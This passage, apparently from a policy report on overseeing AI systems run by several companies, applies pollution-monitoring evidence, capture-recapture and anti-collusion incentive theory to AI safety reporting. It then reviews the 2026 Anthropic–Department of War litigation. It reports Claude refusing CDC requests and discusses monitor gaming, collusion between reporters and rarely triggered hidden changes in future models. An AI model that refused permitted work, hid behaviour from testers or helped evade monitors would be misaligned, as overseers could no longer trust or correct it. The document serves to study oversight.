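The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly against plants far above the limit, and those were the plants that cleaned up. More accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

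Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also warn that the colleges could start colluding with the auditors if the system ran for longer.

Gujarat probably had the better result partly because its checks were more complete. Colleges there repeated the auditors' measurements, while Ecuador's notices covered revenue but not costs. Two other differences may also have contributed. Gujarat's regulator had a record of punishing plants, and the reports being checked came from auditors, who had less to lose from the truth than the plants did.

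Having an outsider assign the checker may not be enough if the checker can do other business with the party it checks. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities and the firms assigned to run their air-quality monitors. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed a contract with its assigned firm, which suggests that cities can use contracts to win over firms they didn't choose. If a regulator assigns an evaluator to an AI developer, the evaluator should therefore disclose any other work it does, or hopes to do, for that developer.

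### Cleaner air on monitored days

A reporter who knows when a check will come can prepare for it. To save money, many US sites that monitor particle pollution take a sample only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

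As in the Hong Kong study, the gap was larger when the incentive was stronger. It exceeded 7 percent after a month in which a county's fine-particle level was above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the county's air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day or measured pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been monitored days. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days, so the official readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

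Local governments may have helped to organize this. When the air is bad, they issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Local governments also see the latest monitoring results, which factories rarely do.

The gap appears to shrink when sites sample more often. At sites that sampled every third day, it was under 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou found a gap at those with no daily monitor nearby.

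The operator of an air-quality monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors collected fewer samples on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33 percent less often on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors tested across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

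Operator C could game its monthly shut-off tests in the same way. If C always runs them on the first Monday of the month, with its best engineers on duty, the regulator learns only that the shut-off works under those conditions. The regulator should choose the dates and keep them secret. It should also list every period when C's logging was down and compare those periods with B's records of blocked messages. C should have to explain outages that repeatedly coincide with trouble, though a few random outages are normal.

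### AI companies' disclosures and outside evidence

Recent studies of AI companies' safety disclosures mostly examine what the companies publish, and seldom have an independent record to compare it with. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies using only information they had released. A company that kept a commitment without publishing evidence would score low, and each company could influence its score by choosing what to publish.

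In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers to see whether a reader could check each claim using the information released with it. Only 21 percent were directly verifiable. The others may be true, but an overseer would need more evidence to find out.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so matching scores in two reports may come from a single measurement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers that use outside evaluators often mention them only in general terms in their system cards and say little about the evaluators' methods.

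*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each test score with who reported it and flagging those that only the developer has reported, which would make copied and unconfirmed scores easier to spot. It also warns that developers may present complete paperwork as evidence of a rigorous evaluation. This would be another form of displacement, because companies would be improving the documentation that others score instead of improving the tests.

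The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice. But the index relies heavily on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's seven reviewers worked largely from public policies, research and company disclosures, plus a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer.

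The Midas Project, a campaign group, compares companies' releases with their own safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it describes a pattern in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Comparisons like this can reveal a broken promise, but they can't show whether a filter or a shut-off works. None of these studies checks a developer's incident count against a host's or a customer's logs, the way Fisman and Wei matched two sets of trade statistics. A regulator with the power to demand both sets of records could make that comparison.

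### Which findings should apply to AI co-operators

Displacement is the finding most likely to carry over, because it requires only that the overseer check some items and not others, and a single company can do it alone.

The incentive test should also work here. Fisman and Wei had 1,663 products to compare, while a regulator may have only three companies, but those companies may log thousands of events, so the regulator can compare kinds of event instead. A quirk in C's software could affect every event of a certain kind and look like evasion, so the regulator should examine how C's logging works before drawing a conclusion.

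Ecuador's third-party records are a more doubtful precedent. A customer there gained a tax deduction by reporting a purchase, while the seller gained by hiding the sale. A, B and C have no such conflict over incident counts, and as business partners they could easily agree on a number to report. Formal models of collusion cover when such an agreement would hold. The regulator can look for records on which the companies' interests conflict. If B charges C for each call to the model, B wants to count every call and C doesn't want to pay for any it didn't make, so their billing records are probably better evidence of how much the agent was used than either company's safety report.

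The Gujarat reform would be harder to copy for AI. It could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, all using standard methods to measure the same pollutants. Only a few evaluators may be able to test a particular AI system, and choosing one at random offers little protection if all of them hope to work for the developer later. Paying them from a central fund and repeating some of their tests would still help, though the repeat tests would have to use the same model version and settings.

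Frequent monitoring should be easier for AI systems than for air. Daily particle sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day, because staff had to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. A host's servers can log every call automatically. But each shut-off test interrupts the service, so the regulator will probably have to settle for occasional tests on dates that C can't predict.

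## What statistics and incentive theory say two reports can prove

Between tests, an overseer has to judge a safeguard from what the parties report. The overseer can use probability theory to calculate how much confidence to place in two matching reports. Statisticians can estimate how many incidents neither party logged, and economists have designed payments meant to make honest reporting the best choice. All these methods depend on an assumption about how the two reporters are related. If that assumption is false, the result can be badly wrong and still look reasonable.

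### How much a second yes adds

Suppose 80 percent of shut-offs like the one on C's refund agent work, so the regulator starts with a probability of 0.8 that this one does. Any party asked about a shut-off says "it works" with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The second figure is high because a party with a broken shut-off may never have tested it, or may not want to admit the fault.

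Now imagine 1,000 such systems, with two parties reporting on each. Among the systems with working shut-offs, the two parties' reports are independent, meaning one party's answer gives no clue to the other's. The same is true among the systems with broken shut-offs.

| Answers | Shut-off works | Shut-off is broken | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yeses | 722 | 50 | 94% |
| One yes, one no | 76 | 100 | 43% |
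| Two noes | 2 | 50 | 4% |

A regulator who hears only from the first party gets a yes for 760 working shut-offs and 100 broken ones, so a single yes raises the probability that a shut-off works from 0.8 to about 0.88. A second, independent yes raises it to about 0.94. If the second party just copies the first, the regulator gets two yeses for all 860 shut-offs, and the probability stays at about 0.88.

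Bayes' rule gives the same results without the table. The regulator converts the starting probability into odds, here 4 to 1, and multiplies them once for each independent report:

new odds = old odds × P(report if the shut-off works) ÷ P(report if it is broken)

A yes multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, and a no multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, two yeses give 4 × 1.9 × 1.9 = 14.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. A yes and a no give 4 × 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.76 to 1, which is a probability of 0.43.

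The two answers don't cancel out, because owners of working shut-offs rarely say no, while owners of broken ones say yes half the time. This depends heavily on the assumed rates. Suppose the no comes from a host that often searches the wrong log and so says no for 30 percent of working shut-offs. Its no then multiplies the odds that the shut-off works by only 0.6. The other party's yes more than offsets that, so the probability ends at 0.82, slightly above where it started.

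Copying weakens the evidence from matching reports but not from conflicting ones. If the second party copies the first half the time and otherwise answers independently, two yeses give a probability of about 0.91. A yes and a no still give 0.43, because the parties can disagree only when the second hasn't copied. An overseer who suspects a common source should therefore discount matching reports and give conflicting ones full weight.

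Asking more parties raises confidence slowly. At these rates, the regulator would need five independent yeses to reach a probability of 0.99. A single yes from a party that gives false assurance only 10 percent of the time would bring the probability to 0.97, slightly higher than three yeses from ordinary reporters would. A blank request that makes the host name the logs it searched would probably help more than another party's signature.

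### Error rates when nobody knows the truth

The rates of 0.95 and 0.5 were assumptions. A regulator might hope to learn the real rates by collecting many pairs of answers, but two reporters usually can't provide enough information. In the example, the regulator would see 772 double yeses, 176 splits and 52 double noes. At least two quite different explanations fit those totals:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
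|---|---|---|
| Shut-offs that work | 80% | 90% |
| Parties say yes if it works | 95% | 92% |
| Parties say yes if it is broken | 50% | 32% |
| Chance it works after two yeses | 94% | 99% |
| Chance it works after a yes and a no | 43% | 75% |

A shut-off that the parties disagree about is probably broken under the first explanation and probably works under the second. No number of further answers from the same two parties would settle which explanation is right.

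The regulator wants to know five things: the share of shut-offs that work, and two error rates for each party. But the two parties' answers provide only three separate facts, because they fall into four groups (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) whose shares add up to 100 percent.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how doctors can work out the error rates of two tests without learning which patients were ill. They give both tests to two groups of patients, one of which has a higher rate of the disease. The results provide six independent numbers, which is enough to solve for the two disease rates and the four error rates. The doctors must assume that the tests are better than guessing, since otherwise a second solution with "ill" and "healthy" swapped would fit equally well.

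Adding a third reporter also works, because three parties' answers provide seven facts about seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for larger panels, such as several doctors assessing the same patients. It starts with a guess at the truth, for example the majority view, and uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

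An AI regulator could try Hui and Walter's approach on two groups of agents, such as those on an old platform and those on a new one. The parties' error rates would have to be the same in both groups, which is doubtful if companies are more reluctant to admit faults in a product they have just launched. Both methods in their basic form also require independent errors. If three parties read the same faulty dashboard, they will constantly agree, and the calculation will rate all three as highly accurate.

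### Estimating the incidents in neither log

Matching two sets of records, as the inspectors did with nursing home falls, reveals events that one party left out. Capture-recapture also estimates how many events both parties left out. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

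Suppose that in one year developer A logs 60 incidents, operator C logs 40, and 24 are in both logs. A caught 24 of C's 40 incidents, or 60 percent. If A is equally good at catching the incidents C missed, then A's 60 incidents are 60 percent of the total, and about 100 occurred:

total = (A's count × C's count) ÷ number in both = (60 × 40) ÷ 24 = 100

C caught 24 of A's 60 incidents, so C's completeness is 40 percent. C logged 40 incidents in all, which implies a total of about 100. The two logs together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so about 24 are in neither.

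When few incidents appear in both logs, the simple formula tends to overestimate the total, and when none do, it fails because it divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives (61 × 41) ÷ 25 − 1, or about 99. The correction matters more for small logs. With counts of 6 and 4 and two incidents in common, it lowers the estimate from 12 to just under 11. Even in the larger example, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and the usual 95 percent range is roughly 81 to 118 incidents.

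The method also needs accurate matching, and both parties must count the same kind of event over the same period. If the regulator failed to link four of the 24 shared incidents because the logs used different time zones, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120.

#### Logs that catch the same events

A more serious problem arises when some incidents are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose there really were 100 incidents, and customers complained about 40 of them:

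| | Incidents | In A's log | In C's log | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer complained | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Nobody complained | 60 | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 31 |

A and C work independently within each row. But both are much better at catching incidents that someone complained about, so their logs overlap more than they would by chance. The formula therefore estimates 60 × 40 ÷ 31, or about 77 incidents, when there were actually 100. The extra overlap also makes A's log look 78 percent complete instead of 60 percent.

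The regulator could correct this by calculating each row separately, which gives 40 and 60. The correction works only if the regulator knows what makes incidents easy to catch and can find that detail in the logs. Incidents that neither party could detect would still be missing from the total.

If the logs tend to catch different events, such as when A records mostly model errors and C records mostly wrong refunds, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. Companies can also manipulate the result. If C logged only incidents that A had already reported, all 40 of C's entries would be in A's log, the formula would give a total of 60, and A's log would appear complete.

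#### Workplace injuries in six US states

In *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden and Ozonoff (2008) applied the method to injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days. They compared claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, with a federal survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, linking the records by details such as the worker's name and the date of injury. At least 90 percent of the links came from exact agreement on eight details. For the rest, two people reviewed possible matches ranked by software.

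In Minnesota, after adjusting for the survey's sampling, there were 112,251 injuries in the compensation records, 117,154 in the survey and 75,916 in both. The simple formula gives a total of about 173,000, with nearly 20,000 in neither source. Across all six states, the estimated number of missed injuries was more than 180,000 for the compensation systems and almost 340,000 for the survey, including about 69,000 that both missed.

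Those figures assume the two sources are independent, and Boden and Ozonoff thought they probably weren't. Employers strongly influence both kinds of report, and in some workplaces the same person fills in both. An injury the worker never mentions to a supervisor rarely reaches either system. Boden and Ozonoff couldn't measure this dependence without a third source or further assumptions, so they recalculated the results for different degrees of it. They expressed the dependence as an odds ratio, which is the odds that an injury is in the compensation records if the survey has it, divided by the odds if the survey doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the sources are independent.

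| Share of injuries in the compensation records | Odds ratio 1 | Odds ratio 3 | Odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Oregon | 77% | 67% | 61% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 53% | 45% |

At an odds ratio of 5, the number of injuries missing from the compensation records rises from 180,000 to more than 450,000. A separate survey of Oregon residents found that 61 percent of injuries in 2002 led to a claim, which fits strong dependence better than independence. But that survey included minor injuries, which people are less likely to claim for, so its result isn't conclusive.

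An AI regulator can do the same recalculation in a minute. In the original example, 24 incidents are in both logs, and the number in neither is 24 times the odds ratio. The total is therefore 100 if A and C log incidents independently, 148 if the odds ratio is 3, and 196 if it is 5. Co-operators are likely to notice the same obvious failures, so the regulator should usually treat the estimate that assumes independence as a minimum.

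Capture-recapture can also show whose incidents go unreported. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* used two registers that together held 82,949 injuries. It estimated that another 13,522 were in neither, and that under-reporting was 50 percent higher among workers in insecure jobs than among those in standard ones. A regulator could compare a host's large and small customers in the same way.

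### Penalties for disagreement

Calculations like these take the reports as given. An overseer can also try to change what the parties have an incentive to report, most obviously by penalizing them when their reports conflict.

Suppose companies B and C both know that a shut-off failed. Admitting the failure costs a company 30 in repairs and embarrassment, and the regulator fines each company 100 if their reports differ.

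| | C admits the failure | C denies it |
|---|---|---|
| B admits the failure | B loses 30, C loses 30 | B loses 130, C loses 100 |
| B denies it | B loses 100, C loses 130 | Neither loses anything |

If B expects C to tell the truth, B does better by admitting the failure and losing 30 than by denying it and losing 100. The same is true for C, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by being the only one to change its report. But if B expects C to deny the failure, B should deny it too. Joint denial is a second equilibrium, and both companies prefer it. They don't need to discuss it, since each can work out what suits the other. A fine of 1,000 wouldn't help, because a company that admitted the failure alone would lose even more.

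Economists met this problem in contracts for employees whose results an employer compares. Demski and Sappington showed in 1984 that such a contract could have one equilibrium that the employer wanted and another that the employees preferred. They proposed paying one employee enough to make honest behaviour the best choice whatever the other did, which costs the employer money.

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, found a solution that costs the employer nothing extra. The employer gives one employee extra options, and that employee can signal how much the other is cheating by choosing among them. The employer sets the payments so that cheating together is no longer an equilibrium and the only equilibrium left is the one the employer wants.

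A simple version for the shut-off would let either company report a failure that the other denies. The regulator would then test the shut-off. If it fails, the company that reported it pays no fine and receives a reward of 50, leaving it 20 ahead after the cost of admitting the failure. The company that denied it still pays 100. Joint denial is now unstable because each company would gain by reporting the failure. If the shut-off works, the accuser pays instead, which discourages false alarms. The 1988 scheme needs no outside test, but the employer has to know a lot about the employees' situation to set the right payments.

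Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, objects that schemes of this kind are typically too complicated to explain how real institutions work. Some allow infinitely many messages in reply to a question with two answers. Some also eliminate bad equilibria by creating situations in which a person can always do slightly better by changing the message again, as in a contest to name the largest number. Real companies in that situation would probably just pick a message. Glover (1994), in *A Simpler Mechanism That Stops Agents from Cheating*, proposed a simpler scheme for a similar problem.

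The prospects are better when both parties can verify the same fact. Glover's scheme for that case lets each party challenge what the others say about it, with payments that make a challenge worthwhile only if the others are lying. Another approach lets a party confess its own misreporting without punishment, which may be easier to ask of business partners than informing on each other. But most of this theory covers parties who deal with each other only once. If B hosts C's systems for years, C can punish B later by moving to another cloud, and a reward of 50 won't make up for that.

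### Paying for silence

C could also pay B to keep quiet. In the example, B gains 20 by reporting the failure and C loses 100. If C secretly gives B 60 to deny it, both end up better off than if B had reported it.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed this problem for a three-level organization. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who can't observe the quality directly. If the engineer can't receive secret payments, the owner can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

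Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The worker can share some of the extra pay with the engineer in return for a good report. In Tirole's extreme example, this makes the engineer's reports worthless, so the owner wouldn't hire an engineer. Between AI companies, the reward could be a discount on computing or early access to a new model instead of money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French tobacco monopoly and an accounting agency as evidence that such coalitions exist. In both, foremen usually sided with their workers, and managers found it hard to get information from them.

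A regulator can counter a bribe by outbidding it. If an unfavorable report would cost C 100, the regulator has to offer B more than 100 to make one. If secret payments are awkward and B gets only half the value of what C gives up, anything above 50 is enough. Rules that make side deals harder to arrange therefore reduce what the regulator must pay for honest reports. Tirole argues that long relationships help coalitions survive, which may be one reason organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A regulator can rotate evaluators in the same way, but would find it hard to replace the companies that run a system.

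The extreme result assumes that the owner learns about quality only from the engineer. If the owner later sees other evidence, such as customers returning faulty parts, the engineer's pay can depend on that too. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, showed that in many settings where the parties don't mind risk, an organization can do as well when they can collude as when they can't. Tirole gives a simple case of this, in which the supervisor bears the whole financial result and so gains nothing by covering for the worker. For AI systems, this suggests making B and C jointly liable for the harm their agent causes. But B and C would have to be able to pay for all of it, and they would still pay nothing for harm that nobody discovers.

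Companies can also collude before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the model to include a worker who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. If C pays B to turn off monitoring for C's account, rewarding B for the incidents it does see won't expose the deal, so the regulator also has to ask about monitoring exemptions.

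### Scoring reports when nobody can verify the fact

Penalties for disagreement work best when both parties know the truth, but often each has only a clue. For example, B may have seen an odd delay after a stop command, while C has a log entry that looks normal. Rewarding them for agreeing would then discourage honest reports of bad news.

The figures from the shut-off example show why. If 0.95 and 0.5 are the chances that a party sees a good sign when the shut-off works and when it is broken, a party that sees a bad sign should lower its estimate that the shut-off works from 0.8 to about 0.29. But it should still expect the other party to see a good sign with probability 0.63, because good signs are common even when shut-offs are broken. If the regulator pays for agreement, the party should therefore say yes.

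*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction, a method for product reviews that avoids this problem. One party reports what it saw, and the regulator uses that report to predict what the other party will say. The regulator then scores the first party on the prediction's accuracy, for example by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other party's actual answer.

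In the example, a yes implies a 90 percent chance that the other party also says yes, and a no implies a 63 percent chance:

| | Other party says yes | Other party says no |
|---|---|---|
| Report yes | −0.11 | −2.28 |
| Report no | −0.46 | −0.99 |

A party that has seen a bad sign expects the other to report yes with probability 0.63. If it honestly reports no, its average score is −0.66. If it lies and reports yes, it is more likely to receive the −2.28 penalty, and its average score falls to −0.91. Honesty is therefore the better choice as long as the other party is also honest. The regulator can add a fixed payment so that nobody loses money by taking part.

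The main objection is that both parties can score higher by lying together. If they always say yes, each scores −0.11 every time, whereas honest reporting averages about −0.38. Miller and colleagues suggest balancing the payments so that one party's gain is another's loss and the group as a whole can't profit. This needs at least three reporters, and the companies would still have their original reason to lie, which is to avoid the consequences of a reported failure. The regulator could also have an outside expert investigate suspicious patterns, or wait until it has all the reports and then randomly choose which to compare. With only two or three co-operators, though, there are few comparisons to choose from.

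The method also requires the regulator to know the probabilities, and the parties to accept them. C may know something the regulator doesn't, such as that B's monitoring can't detect a certain kind of failure. C can then predict B's answer better than the regulator, and may score higher by reporting what it expects B to say instead of what it saw. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for this private information separately, so the regulator can use it in the prediction.

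The regulator can in principle overcome large conflicts of interest by making each point worth more, but this makes the scheme expensive. In the example, honesty about a bad sign is worth only about a quarter of a point, so if admitting a failure would cost C $1 million, a point would have to be worth about $4 million. An honest company that saw a good sign would then lose about $9 million whenever the other party said no, about one time in ten, and few regulators could defend such a penalty.

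## Court records and reporting on AI systems run by more than one organization

Scoring rules and penalties work only if both parties are answering the same question. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued in two courts about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude, its AI model, on military systems. They were often talking about different versions of Claude or different periods. Each side had to file evidence and could challenge the other's, so the court records show the two joint operators' conflicting accounts in unusual detail.

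### Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, has used Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic develops for national security users. The Department deploys the models but gets them through other companies' platforms, including those of cloud providers, and contractors build them into their own products.

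Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, and on February 26, 2026 it publicly refused to go further. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3 under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

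The Department's main claims come from a four-page March 2 memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Anthropic answered in public statements, court briefs and sworn declarations from two executives.

| Subject | The Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A model already installed | Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during an operation | Anthropic has no access to it and no "kill switch" |
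| The next version | Anthropic could hide changes in it | The Department tests each version before approving it |
| Military decisions | Anthropic asked for an "approval role" | The Department makes them, and Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation |
| An executive's question about one operation | It raised doubts about whether Claude would keep working | Anthropic had no objection to the use |

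#### Models already installed

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She ruled without a trial, and both sides had agreed that she could decide on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for the legal publication Lawfare.

Anthropic states in its declarations that its role ends when it hands over the model. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has no way to access it. Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model before the Department approves it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise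 the tests.

This is still a self-report, though the executives made it under penalty of perjury. Its main strength is that the other side could check it. The Department uses the systems on which Claude is installed, and its lawyers were trying to defeat Anthropic's case, but they offered no log entry showing outside access, though a single one would have helped them. They relied on Anthropic's description of the tests in their own argument and told Lin that live access was not the Department's "true concern". Because the Department had the records and a reason to object, its silence is much better evidence than that of a customer who may have thrown an auditor's letter away.

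Lin did not inspect the systems herself. A judge deciding without a trial can accept a fact if the other side offers no evidence against it, so her finding is only as reliable as the Department's search for such evidence. The finding also covers only what Anthropic can do alone. When Anthropic withdrew two models from Amazon's cloud in June, it also could not cut off access itself, and asked Amazon to do it. An overseer of the military systems should therefore ask the contractors and cloud providers whether they could cut off Claude, and whether they would do so at Anthropic's request.

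#### Risk scores that Anthropic can't see

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker safeguards. A monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for the Department was only a contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

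Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from its logs whether the Department was keeping to the policy, so a report from Anthropic of no known violations would be weak evidence of compliance. The risk scores would be more useful, but only if someone on the Department's side keeps them and lets the regulator see them.

The Department's access to the system also made its main accusation easier to test. If Anthropic had altered or interrupted a model, there should have been traces in the Department's own systems. Michael told the court that the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. Lin noted that the Department did not claim to have found any. An unfinished audit can't rule out intrusions, but an overseer could ask for its scope and results.

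#### The "approval role"

Michael's memo accused Anthropic of asking for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which could mean an Anthropic employee signing off on missions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

In a declaration on March 24, Michael explained what he had meant. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

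If Michael remembers the meeting correctly, both descriptions are partly true. Anthropic was offering a way around its own ban, and in an emergency the Department would have needed the company's permission to use it. A commander could reasonably dislike that. But only the contract required that permission. Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy technically, so the Department could have gone ahead without calling and faced a contract dispute afterwards. Notes taken at the meeting would be better evidence than either side's later description of it.

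#### Refusals at a health agency

The Department's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin traced the refusals to the agency's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

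The incident shows that Anthropic's choices can stop a government user from getting work done, but it is poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave on a military system. Anthropic said that, apart from the contract negotiations, its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance, and the Department did not dispute this.

The other court, the D.C. Circuit, gave refusals more weight. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had kept it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". "Government users" is a broad category. If those occasions include Claude's refusals at the CDC, the sentence is accurate, but a reader could easily think Claude had failed the military. An incident report that named the model version and the customer would have prevented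 the confusion.

#### A question about an operation

Michael also relied on an Anthropic executive's comment to a contractor about a military operation. He wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives more background from the court's opinion. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, Anthropic had told the software company Palantir that it was concerned about Claude's part in the US operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

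The records Lin reviewed don't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and neither side disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection.

The executive spoke to the contractor, so the Department's version is second-hand unless it has the original message. An overseer could ask the contractor for the exact words, the date and any reply, without revealing the Department's version. The answer might still support the Department's concern, because a supplier that questions one operation could refuse to support the next, even if it can't interrupt the current one.

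#### Later versions of Claude

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version through training, and that the Department can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The majority did not find that Anthropic could access an installed model.

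Anthropic doesn't deny that training Claude gives it real power. It trains Claude on a constitution, a document of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The Department can keep an old version for as long as it likes, but it will eventually want a better one, and Anthropic decides how that one behaves.

The Department made this argument in California too, where it warned that Anthropic could "poison" a future model. Lin was not persuaded. The Department decides when to install a new version and first tests it on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for. It offered no evidence that those tests would miss a harmful change, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

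The Department's tests should easily catch a new Anthropic model that refuses ordinary military questions. A change that takes effect only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find, because testers can try only a small share of possible prompts. Lin's order describes how the testing works but gives no figure for how often it catches a hidden change. That figure would have helped settle the technical dispute. The Department could estimate it by planting changes and counting how many its testers find.

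Many of the statements that seemed to conflict apply to different models or times:

| Statement | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude | A version already installed on the Department's systems |
| Anthropic determines how Claude behaves | Each new version, before the Department tests it |
| Anthropic can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | The commercial version |
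| Anthropic can't see what users ask | Claude Gov on the Department's systems |
| Claude refused requests from a health agency | The commercial version, in 2025 |

All five can be true at once, so an overseer who asked "Can Anthropic change how Claude behaves?" could get both yes and no as honest answers. In the invented case, developer A says that it can't stop C's refund agent, but the regulator can't infer from this whether A has influence over the next model. The regulator should ask separately about the installed version and its replacement, and ask who decides when to switch.

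Sorting the claims by version doesn't resolve the parties' other disagreements, which were about what people had said at a meeting and to a contractor, and whether the Department could trust Anthropic.

#### Two laws and two results

The rulings came out in opposite directions mainly because the judges applied different definitions of a supply chain risk:

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
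|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Does the court require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
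| Result | The judge set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

The D.C. majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference. It also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Lin treated the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation as unfounded. The D.C. majority decided the case on other grounds, so an overseer shouldn't treat the two rulings as disagreeing about that claim.

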